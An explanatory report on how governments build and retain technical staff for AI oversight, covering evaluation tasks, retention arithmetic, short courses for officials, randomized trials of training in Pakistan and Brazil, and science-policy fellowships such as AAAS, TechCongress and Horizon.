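# How Governments Build In-House Technical Expertise to Oversee AI

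## What technical expertise oversight needs, and how to tell whether it lasts

In government oversight of artificial intelligence, public officials examine AI systems and the companies that build them, and act on what they find. A government has oversight capacity to the extent that its own staff can do this. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are built by a few companies.

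Few governments employed people for this work before 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November of that year. The United States has a testing center, CAISI, inside its Commerce Department, and the European Commission has an AI Office that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. Governments also use older, smaller arrangements. They send officials on short courses, host scientists on fellowships of about a year, run hiring drives for technologists on fixed-term contracts, and borrow staff from companies and universities on secondment, which lets them keep a job with their home employer. Some place a scientific adviser in each department or fund an office of technology assessment, which studies the likely effects of a technology to inform legislators.

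### The work

The EU's rules are a good example of what officials receive from AI companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how a company must warn the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk". Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, the company also submits a framework explaining how it will find and reduce risks and, by the time of release, a report on that model with test results and safeguards. Companies must also report serious incidents. California and New York have their own disclosure laws. Some of the material concerns models that the public never sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should tell regulators about models they use in-house, from capabilities to safety measures.

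One job is to read all this critically. Another is model evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. A government can run evaluations itself or check those a company ran.

Applying the rules also takes expertise. The EU code calls for "appropriate" or "state of the art" measures and lets companies justify their choice, so an official who doesn't know the state of the art can't contest the justification. Investigating incidents is harder still. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that when an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) causes harm, the fault may lie in the model, in a tool it used or in the way a customer set it up, and several companies may each hold part of the record. Finally, someone has to explain the results to ministers and legislators, who will decide what to do and mostly won't read the underlying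 reports.

### Three levels of competence

These jobs require different amounts of knowledge. The lowest useful level is literacy, which means being able to follow a briefing, know roughly what an evaluation can establish, and ask a sensible question about it. A minister rarely needs to know more, as long as someone nearby does.

That someone needs to be capable of informed scrutiny, which means spotting what a company left out. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did exactly this with safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader who had only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed,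 and in which direction. For 64% of the changes the answer was no. On a looser standard, which accepts an account that names the commitment or its general type without the direction of change, the figure was 30%. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the companies' accounts missed weakenings more often than strengthenings, by 70% to 52%. (A language model helped with the first pass of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

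The result matters for staffing because the law leaves officials to find the changes themselves. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The justification must explain why the framework changed but need not list what changed, so an official who wants a list must compare the two versions. That takes no laboratory or access to a model, but it does take someone who understands why removing one named test from a list could be important.

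The same kind of reading is useful for model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, across 100 model cards, technical categories of information appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. For models that anyone can download, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that warn of harmful content in general terms and give no test method or observed failure. A reader needs more than basic literacy to recognize how little information such a section contains.

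The highest level of expertise is original technical work, in which staff run their own tests. They must design tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can, and attack its safeguards. If the model doesn't do the dangerous thing, they must judge whether it can't or whether they failed to draw it out. Very few people are good at this, and most of them have other job offers.

### Why buying advice does not replace in-house knowledge

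A government short of such people could pay consultants or contractors instead, but this has limits. The classic account of why comes from management research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what people in the firm already know.

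The argument starts with individuals, who remember and use new facts by linking them to old ones. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. The earlier knowledge has to be solid before anything attaches to it, so brief exposure isn't enough.

If an organisation appoints one expert to follow the field and explain developments to everyone else, the other staff still need some background of their own to understand the explanations. Relying on one person is especially risky when technology moves fast, because nobody can predict which part of the organisation will need a given piece of news. Hiring experts is not enough, because new technical staff take a considerable time to become effective. Much of their usefulness depends on knowing how the organisation makes decisions,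 who knows what, and which problems are pressing, and they learn this by working there.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice that the field has become important. By the time it notices, catching up costs more than keeping up would have, which makes the investment even less attractive.

Cohen and Levinthal tested this idea on research spending by firms, so it applies to ministries only by analogy, though the analogy seems good. Suppose a contractor tells a ministry that a model poses little risk of helping with cyberattacks. Without its own specialists, the ministry can't tell whether the test was hard enough or what to ask next. Cohen and Levinthal report that companies that do their own research make better use of other people's. If the same is true of ministries, a small in-house testing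 team is useful partly because it helps the people around it understand outside work.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also considers in-house skill in evaluating regulations essential, even for overseeing reviews by outsiders. It recommends a "critical mass" of analysts who can learn from each other. In a 2007 working paper summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, Tremolet argues that outsourced regulation can succeed only if the regulator keeps investing in its own capacity.

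Outside advice does not always drive out in-house skill. The British public sector spent more than £3 billion on consultancy in 2023–24, according to the University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector*, and critics often say that such spending hollows out the state. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond hollowing out*, tested this claim in 125 English public hospitals over six years and found no sign that consultants replaced in-house managers. Hospitals with more managers bought more advice, but those where a larger share of managers did internal consulting work bought less. The study covered hospital managers rather than AI engineers, but the pattern suggests that the skills an organisation keeps matter as well as the number of people.

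More ambitious proposals would hand most of the checking to private bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors under public supervision, partly because most governments struggle to build and keep the expertise at scale. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government authorise several competing private regulators. Either scheme would reduce the original testing a government must do, but the government would still need officials capable of the informed scrutiny required to tell a competent auditor from a bad one.

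### Why governments lack these people

Pay is the most familiar reason. Governments usually have fixed pay scales, and AI companies can easily outbid them. The problem also affects local government. *Fault Lines* (2026) notes that technology companies can often offer substantially more than British local councils, and suggests that councils hire for demonstrated skills rather than prestigious credentials.

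Hiring procedures also make recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues describe slow recruitment at the EU AI Office (which reportedly had 125 staff in all roles in late 2025), rigid employment rules, and pressure to balance posts among member states. The office also competes for specialists with national authorities building their own teams. Work on weapons or cyberattacks may require access to classified information, in which case recruits must pass security vetting. Vetting delays their start and, in the United States, generally rules out foreign citizens.

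Ball, who is sceptical of a central AI regulator, concedes that by most accounts the British and American institutes recruited well, attracting experts willing to accept fixed pay scales and slow hiring for the sake of public service. He therefore does not list hiring among the problems specific to government.

Hiring doesn't solve the problem of access, though. Skilled testers without access have little to test and probably won't stay long. Most outside evaluators get what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls black-box access, which means they send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. Some government institutes have seen more, including internal documents and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Companies mostly take part voluntarily, so evaluators depend on their goodwill. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it has legal powers to investigate.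 Writing about AI for diplomacy and defence, Pozniak and Sania (2026) say in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments must build the capacity to engage with the systems and developers must provide access to them.

### Four tests of durable competence

Technical expertise lasts if an institution still has it and uses it after the first recruits, the first funding or the government that founded the institution has gone. An impressive list of names at the launch is poor evidence of this, and four questions give a better test.

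Whether expertise lasts depends partly on whether staff stay or at least leave their knowledge behind. Departures matter less if successors inherit working test software, written methods and records of past cases, but these can't preserve everything. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that much of the useful knowledge comes from experience inside the organisation, an office that replaces everyone every year will keep relearning its job.

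The best evidence that decision-makers use the experts' work is a decision that changed, such as a rule that officials rewrote after a test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies a checkable version of this standard to governments' own use of AI by looking for a published inspection report and then for public records showing that agencies adopted the recommendations. Confidential advice leaves no such record, so an outsider will miss some successes and some failures.

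A permanent post and a published budget help an expert body survive a change of government, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* looks for both. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, add that funding must continue after the first announcement. Even if a body survives, the task that justified it may not. Britain's institute has kept going, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in its mandate in 15 months.

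One test of an AI office is whether it can reach conclusions that are unwelcome to whoever provides its staff, money or access to models. Ball observes that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise, even when nobody is corrupt. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, and Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Convincing evidence of an AI office's independence would be an unwelcome finding followed by continued access and funding. A lack of public disputes is hard to interpret, since the company may have quietly fixed the problem or the office may have ignored it.

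### The arithmetic of staying

The first of these tests has a simple formula behind it. Once arrivals and departures balance,

headcount = yearly intake × average stay.

Suppose a government recruits 20 fellows a year for one year each, so it always has 20. If 30% of them stay for five more years, the average stay rises to 1 + (0.3 × 5) = 2.5 years and the headcount rises to 50, made up of the 20 current fellows and 30 who stayed on. The figures below show the effect of changing the intake or the share who stay.

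| Yearly intake | Share staying five more years | Current fellows | Stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 60% | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 | 30% | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Doubling the yearly intake from 20 to 40 fellows adds 50 people, while doubling the share who stay from 30% to 60% adds only 30. But improving retention needs no extra recruits from a market where governments struggle to find any. Starting from 20 fellows and a 30% share, raising retention by ten percentage points adds as many people as recruiting four more fellows every year. An office of 50 also has more experienced staff if it takes in 20 fellows a year and 30% stay than if it takes in 50 and none stay, because in the second case nobody ever has more than a year's experience.

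The difference grows if a new government stops recruiting. An office of one-year fellows is empty a year later. The office with 20 fellows and a 30% share still has 30 people after one year, 12 after four (the length of a US presidential term) and none after six. Real departures are less orderly, and the people with the best outside offers may leave first, in which case the headcount overstates how much expertise remains.

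The main arrangements differ in how much of this staying power they can offer, and in whose money pays for it.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Typical length | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | Literacy for existing staff | Days to weeks | The department, a university or a foundation |
| Fellowship | A scientist's time, and a possible recruit | About a year | Often a foundation or learned society |
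| Fixed-term hiring drive | Working technologists | Two to four years | The government |
| Secondment | Current knowledge from a company or university | Months to a few years | The home employer, the government or both |
| Departmental adviser | Senior advice and a check on the use of evidence | A few years per person, in a standing post | The department |
| Technology assessment office | Studies of technologies and policy options | Standing body | The legislature |
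| Dedicated institute | Its own tests and research | Standing body | A ministry |

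## Short courses for officials and legislators

Short courses avoid the difficulty of hiring experts by teaching people who already work for the government. They are also cheap, since officials keep their jobs, spend between an hour and a couple of weeks of working time on them, and can often learn online alongside thousands of others. These courses usually give officials AI literacy, and the more demanding ones come closer to preparing them to scrutinize AI in an informed way.

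Organisers can measure attendance, participants' satisfaction, their test scores after the course, and whether they later made different decisions. Most published figures cover attendance and satisfaction because those are the easiest to measure. Decisions matter most for oversight, and a popular course may not change them.

### From an online hour to nine months

In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to provide AI training for federal staff at least once a year. The training is for civilian employees who manage programmes, buy or test systems, handle logistics or estimate costs, and agency heads can add others. The Defense Department and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons are exempt. The curriculum must cover how AI works, how it could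 benefit the government, what risks it poses (including discrimination and loss of privacy), how to reduce them, and where the technology is heading. OMB must update the material at least every two years, and the training requirement expires in October 2032.

The Act requires much less about results. OMB must have a way to measure participation and collect feedback, but it doesn't have to find out whether participants learned anything.

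The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the courses with OMB. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) describes 21 sessions that autumn, with separate tracks on buying AI, on leadership and policy, and on the technology itself. The teachers came from institutions including Stanford, Princeton and George Washington University's law school. More than 14,000 people registered, from nearly 200 government organisations, and participants gave an average satisfaction rating of 92%. Demand was strong, and by late September GSA had already counted 41% more registrations than the year before. But the sessions were free and online, so some people who registered may not have attended, and the satisfaction rating doesn't measure how much participants remembered.

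A newer federal course, GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, is more demanding. It has nine weekly one-hour sessions, starting in July 2026, on how to design, test and deploy AI agents. Participants need some background in software engineering. They read chapters and take a quiz before each session, and the instructor uses the results to correct misunderstandings. To earn professional credit, however, they need only attend for 50 minutes and submit three short quizzes during the session, whether or not their answers are correct.

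*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the training duty among 94 government-wide AI requirements but doesn't assess whether the courses worked. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors. When GAO asked officials what makes buying AI difficult, they mentioned limited access to technical experts who can judge vendors' proposals, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. A few hours of teaching can't give contracting officers that expertise, so the shortage doesn't show that the courses failed. A bill introduced in 2025, *H.R. 3775*, would extend the training to supervisors, managers and frontline data and technology staff, according to the Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown (2025), one of its sponsors.

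Universities also teach legislators' staff. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, for example, brings congressional aides to its campus for a boot camp of about three days. The British government asked every civil servant to spend about seven hours learning about data in autumn 2023 as part of its One Big Thing campaign, which focused on AI in 2025.

Imperial College London runs a much smaller and longer programme, which it calls a fellowship although participants stay in their government jobs. The college's *From Theory to Practice* follows the 2025 cohort of twenty senior civil servants over nine months. Its *Imperial AI Policy Fellowship Programme* sets out the following year's format, which includes four days on campus, at least five meetings with an academic mentor, and a project that ends in a written piece. The lectures assume no programming experience and cover large language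 models (the systems behind chatbots), risks and security, deployment, and hardware.

Some participants hardly need an introductory course. Imperial College London's list of fellows includes deputy directors for student finance and energy resilience, but also a lead data engineer and a defence ministry engineer who works on robotics. Another fellow ran AI policy analysis at the science ministry, with 18 analysts whose work included regulation and AISI. Even a modest gain in understanding could matter a good deal in that job.

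The projects have produced usable work. A fellow from the energy department and an Imperial researcher wrote an internal paper on explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a system gave a particular answer. Another collaboration led to a paper on defence AI and continuing contact with the Ministry of Defence. An official who has spent months with a mentor also knows whom to call about the next problem, which may be more useful than the lectures.

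Most of the projects, however, concern the government's own use of AI. The American courses have a similar focus because Congress aimed them at people who buy and manage systems. Buying an AI tool and overseeing the company that built it require some of the same knowledge, such as how to judge a test result, but an official could finish either programme without reading a developer's safety framework.

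At the 2025 cohort's final session, government evaluation specialists advised the fellows to record a baseline before introducing an AI tool and to use randomised comparisons where they could. This is good advice, and course providers could also follow it when evaluating their courses. Imperial's accounts of the programme rely on projects and testimonials.

### Trials in Pakistan and Brazil

The best causal evidence that teaching changes officials' decisions comes from outside AI. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports a randomised trial of teaching econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use, among other things, to separate causes from coincidences. The trial took place at the academy that trains entrants to Pakistan's elite civil service. The participants were about 200 new recruits who had just passed a competitive exam that some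 15,000 people sit each year, although the paper calls them deputy ministers and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them senior.

Each recruit chose between the econometrics textbook *Mastering 'Metrics* and a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery then decided which one they got. Those who chose the textbook had a 60% chance of receiving it, and those who chose the self-help book had an 85% chance of receiving that. The researchers could therefore compare people who had wanted the same book but received different ones.

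Both groups then wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and a second essay of the same length on how they would apply it in their jobs. About four months after the lottery, they attended an online workshop with a half-hour lecture by one of the book's authors, presentations by the writers of the best essays, and a discussion. The exercise counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and results at the academy affect later postings.

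The recruits retained what they learned, at least for some months. In the academy's regular assessments, which the researchers had not requested, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger effect would move an average recruit to about the 79th percentile. Teamwork scores didn't change.

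Six months after the lottery, the researchers asked the recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs in one town. They then showed everyone a summary of a randomised study that found deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% two decades later. Among recruits trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from people who had previously guessed that the effect was below 13%, as it should if they were responding to the evidence, because only they had underestimated the effect. Recruits who had read the self-help book mostly kept their original beliefs.

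The trained recruits also became willing to spend more public money on randomised trials and less on correlational data, while the value they put on senior bureaucrats' advice stayed the same. In slides on the same experiment, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that the training tripled the funding recommended for policies backed by a randomised trial and had no effect on funding for policies without such evidence.

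These effects are very large for one book and a workshop, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. The trial covered a single year's intake at one academy, and Mehmood and colleagues call for replication before anyone applies the effect sizes elsewhere. The deworming choice was an exercise, although officials of similar rank faced a real version of it at the time. The trained recruits had also just written graded essays on a book that praises randomised trials, so they could guess which answer their teachers would like. The researchers tried to counter this by telling everyone to pick the computer labs, and the trained group still moved towards deworming. This partly addresses the concern, but the academy's assessments are more convincing evidence that recruits learned than the exercise is that their decisions changed.

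Evidence from Brazil is stronger on that point because it concerns real policies. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of municipalities that held a convention for mayors in Brasília. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, went through studies showing that such letters increase payment, and handed out a printed summary. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

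Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers surveyed local officials on whether their municipalities were using the letters. In the group without invitations, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Because 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the average effect across everyone invited was only about 4 points. This average is more useful to a government deciding whether to hold such sessions, and it is still a good result for a 45-minute session.

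Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked simply by telling mayors that the letters existed, or by drawing their attention to unpaid taxes. A plain recommendation with no research behind it might have done just as well. But attendance had no effect on the use of financial incentives for paying taxes, which is a different policy. The mayors' beliefs about the letters also remained changed at the follow-up, and their tax officials' beliefs had changed too.

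A separate experiment tested whether 764 municipal officials wanted research findings. On average, they gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. Most then moved their estimates towards the finding, and moved them further when the study was larger, but about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

The table shows how much more the two trials can tell a government than the figures for the AI courses can.

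| Course | Attendance | Satisfaction | Tested knowledge | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal series, 2024 | 14,000 registered | 92% | None reported | None reported |
| US course on AI agents, 2026 | Checked at each session | None reported | Quizzes, but credit doesn't depend on the answers | None reported |
| Imperial, 2025 | 20 fellows | Testimonials | A project, no test | None reported |
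| Econometrics, Pakistan | About 90% took part | None reported | Scores 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher | Choice of deworming rose from 40% to 80%, in an exercise |
| Research session, Brazil | 37.9% of those invited | None reported | No test, but beliefs changed | Use of the letters rose by 10 points |

### What carries over to AI

The Brazilian result should apply best to facts that officials can act on in one easy step. AI oversight has a few such facts. For instance, an official who hears about the gap in California's disclosure rules can start comparing versions of safety frameworks the next day.

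The Pakistani course taught a habit of judgement, which is closer to what informed scrutiny requires. An AI equivalent might teach officials to ask how hard the testers tried before accepting a reassuring result. A well-designed course could plausibly instil this habit, particularly if it included graded work that counts towards a career, but neither experiment tested this.

The teachers in both countries had solid studies to present, and no company stood to lose money if officials believed them. In AI, the evidence often comes from the company under examination, and specialists disagree about what a given evaluation establishes. The mayors could also order the letters themselves. A junior official at a regulator who spots a weak safety test after taking a course must still persuade several layers of managers.

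### Knowledge that goes out of date

A description of what AI models can do may be wrong within months, whereas an econometrics textbook is useful for decades. A live programme can keep up with these changes. At the Imperial cohort's last session, for example, a professor lectured on how quickly reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had changed during the nine-month course.

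GSA planned to load recordings of its 2024 sessions into agencies' learning systems in early 2025, so employees could still be watching them long after the examples were out of date. In mid-October 2026, GSA's *Events and training* page listed one upcoming event, a hackathon, and otherwise directed members to past material. The AI Training Act requires updates at least every two years, and the 2026 course on agents shows that GSA does add new subjects, but two years is a long time in this field.

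It seems right for courses to teach things that change slowly, such as the difference between a fair test and a weak one, or why a result means little without a baseline. The Pakistani trial supports this, since the recruits applied general principles to a study they hadn't seen before. But officials also need current facts. An official who understands testing very well but whose idea of what models can do is two years old will ask about the wrong dangers. Regular short briefings for past participants would probably help more than repeating the whole course, but someone has to know the field well enough to write them. Courses therefore work best in a government that already has some specialists, and are a poor substitute for hiring them.

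### Courses taught by AI companies

Governments with few in-house specialists need outside teachers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes universities across Africa, Asia and Latin America that lack advanced computing resources, up-to-date curricula and specialised staff. Companies are an obvious alternative source of teachers.

Pakistan is quickly expanding its AI training for officials, partly with help from companies. Kaleem (2026), in *MoITT to train 10,000 officials in AI skills*, reports that the information technology ministry is organising workshops with "leading industry partners". The government has also added AI to the curriculum for new civil servants, according to CW Pakistan. It runs a leadership programme for senior officials with Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese technology group's cloud computing business. The programme covers strategy,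 implementation, governance and practical uses, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud* (2026).

A company that sells AI services may teach officials to see AI mainly as something to buy. But the company knows its own systems better than most outsiders do, its syllabus includes governance, and officials may otherwise have no course at all.

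Evidence from Pakistan suggests that the emphasis of a course does matter. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports another randomised trial with elite officials, this time of workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and affected how much funding they allocated to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to material on AI fairness activism, which made them less willing to adopt AI and reduced the funding they allocated. Citizens rated the officials' efforts higher after the AI training and lower after the fairness material.

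The same team found that teaching also shifted officials' values. *Altruism in governance* (2024) reports that training junior officials in the usefulness of empathy doubled their blood donations, but only when blood banks asked for blood of their exact type.

A company could therefore influence policy without telling officials anything false, by spending four sessions on benefits and one on risks. Critics of AI could do the reverse, and the trial can't show which group of officials spent public money better. To limit such influence, a government can write the syllabus itself, disclose who paid, and have people with opposing interests teach the same class. The AI Training Act partly does this by putting both benefits and risks on the curriculum and encouraging OMB to bring in experts from companies, universities, government and nonprofits.

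## Fellowships that place scientists in legislatures and ministries

A fellowship places someone who already understands the technology in a legislator's office or an agency for about a year, where they learn how government works. An outside funder often pays the salary, so the host gets a scientist at little or no cost and has time to assess a possible recruit.

The long-running American example is the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that placed its first fellows in 1973. Two newer programmes concentrate on technology. TechCongress, founded in 2015, places technologists in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks since 2022. (The Presidential Innovation Fellows, despite their name, are government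 employees on fixed terms and have more in common with hiring drives.)

### From application to the end of the year

AAAS accepts US citizens with a doctorate in science or a master's in engineering, according to the University of Chicago. TechCongress defines a technologist more loosely. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme at first looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering, but has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers. It typically gets 200 to 300 applications per cycle, according to New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, so a class of 15 would mean accepting 5% to 8%. Horizon's applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

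Horizon also tries to select people who will stay. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that a fellowship that pays too well attracts people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. At the time, most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000. By 2026 the range was $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience, according to Rutgers University. A fellow at the top of that range could take a pay cut to become a legislative aide.

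Horizon then trains its fellows for about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, teaching them who makes policy and how to write for policymakers. TechCongress runs a three-week orientation in Washington. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* describes training spread over the fellowship year, with workshops on policy, communications and leadership and a midyear career conference.

Fellows and offices then interview each other. An office's interest often depends on its committee work, because a legislator on a committee that handles technology has to ask questions about it. In *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) gave committee assignments as the reason for seven of ten decisions to host a fellow. A TechCongress fellow reports to a senior member of the office's staff and does much the same work as other staff.

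Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors about the fellows' work. Seven fellows had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped prepare hearings, and five had used private meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills. The meetings suited them especially well, because lobbyists visit constantly and a fellow can tell when a technical claim is wrong. AI oversight needs this kind of informed scrutiny, and most offices have nobody else who can do it.

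Fellows became useful fairly quickly. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required, though another said he probably created more work than he saved at the beginning. Supervisors and fellows mostly said that fellows took on real responsibility within a month or two. But when Shorr asked about longer terms, some said fellows became fully effective after a year, which is when a one-year fellowship ends.

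Some scientists stay on as fellows. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, says it keeps AAAS fellows for one or two years, and Horizon also offers fellowships of up to two years. Others return to a laboratory or company, move to a different part of government, or take a permanent job with their host.

### Fifty years of AAAS fellows

The AAAS fellowship program began with seven fellows in congressional offices and now works with about 30 scientific societies, according to AAAS's *Program History*. It places more than 250 fellows a year across all three branches of the federal government and has over 4,000 alumni, according to STPF Alumni's *Who We Are*. The National Science Foundation alone has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000.

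The number of fellows who stay in government is harder to establish. AAAS describes its alumni as working in academia, government, nonprofits and industry, and it tracks them through surveys. In a newsletter, AAAS (2019) asked former fellows to update their email addresses before the next survey. People who left policy years ago may be less likely to respond, which would make retention look higher than it is.

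Even a complete survey would not solve the problem of self-selection. Scientists who apply to spend a year in Washington probably already have some interest in a policy career. If half of the fellows later work in government, the fellowship may have changed their careers, or the program may have selected people who would have gone into government anyway.

The best available evidence on this comes from other fellowships. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes: the Presidential Management Fellows Program, Foster America, the Public Rights Project and Govern for America. The Harvard researchers compared fellows with finalists who had similar backgrounds and motivation but did not take part. They measured how each group's employment changed over time, which removes any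 fixed difference between the groups.

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law and software. If the result held for science fellowships, three of every ten fellows would be in government the following year because of the programme.

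That condition may well not hold, because none of the four programmes specialises in scientists, and an AI engineer has better-paid alternatives than most young public servants. The Presidential Management Fellows Program also put graduates directly into federal jobs that agencies could make permanent, a much easier route than a congressional office can offer. The method also can't rule out that selectors chose finalists whose commitment to government was about to grow. Still, self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of a 30-point gap. The study measured only where people worked, so it can't show whether anyone used their expertise.

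Several states have copied the model. California's version, run by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), places scientists with doctorates in the state government in Sacramento. *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (Alberts, Brady and colleagues, 2025) advises other states to find local champions early. In 2008 CCST set up an advisory committee of ten people from universities, industry, philanthropy and government, some of whom had worked with AAAS in Washington. The paper is a review by people involved in the programme and has no comparison group, so it is more useful for starting a fellowship than for judging whether fellowships leave lasting expertise.

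### TechCongress and Horizon

TechCongress had placed about 140 technologists by early 2026. It placed 14 in 2025 and hoped to place 20 in 2026, but the 2026 class had 15, according to its *Where They're Serving*. One of the 15, a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn, went to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Another, an engineer with machine learning experience, joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

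Horizon is growing faster. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest class, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. At the salaries it advertises, a class that size would cost between $2.7 million and $6.7 million a year in pay. Some fellows go to think tanks, so not all of them add to government expertise. The newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship offers experienced AI and cybersecurity specialists one-year posts in federal offices, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

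In a call for applicants that appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni hold full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress reports that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. These figures aren't comparable with each other or with the share of fellows who stay in their host office.

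| Programme | Reported result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS | Over 4,000 alumni | How many work in government |
| TechCongress | Over two-thirds stay in the public sector | How long they stay, and in which jobs |
| Horizon | Over 90% in policy or government jobs | How many of these jobs are at think tanks |

Some alumni hold jobs that matter for AI oversight. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) names five fellows who became congressional staff that year. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Another is a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and a third covers technology exports for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

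Tracing a law to a fellow is much harder. TechCongress credits its fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from Xinjiang. It also says they helped draft a House antitrust report on technology monopolies and organise a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. New America reports that TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, has also said fellows wrote the technology provisions in pandemic relief packages.

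The more modest of these claims are easy to believe, because Shorr found fellows doing that sort of work on hearings. The legislative claims come from the programme, though, and so many people shape a law that one person's contribution is hard to isolate. A fellow may well have been essential to a particular clause, but establishing that would take drafts or testimony from others who worked on the law.

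Shorr's evaluation doesn't settle the question either. It aimed to explain how fellows work well, and it states that it wasn't judging performance or looking for weaknesses. A separate confidential report covered some changes to the programme. The interviewees' satisfaction is therefore encouraging but weak evidence about the programme's effects.

### What TechCongress's retention amounts to

TechCongress reports that it had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and that 35 of them (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. The 35 appear to include everyone who ever made the move, so some have probably left since.

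With 15 fellows a year, a 27% share adds about four new staff members annually. If each stays for three years after the fellowship, Congress will have about 27 technologists from the programme at any time, 15 of them current fellows and 12 former ones. If they stay for five years, the total is 35, or about one for every 15 of Congress's 535 voting members.

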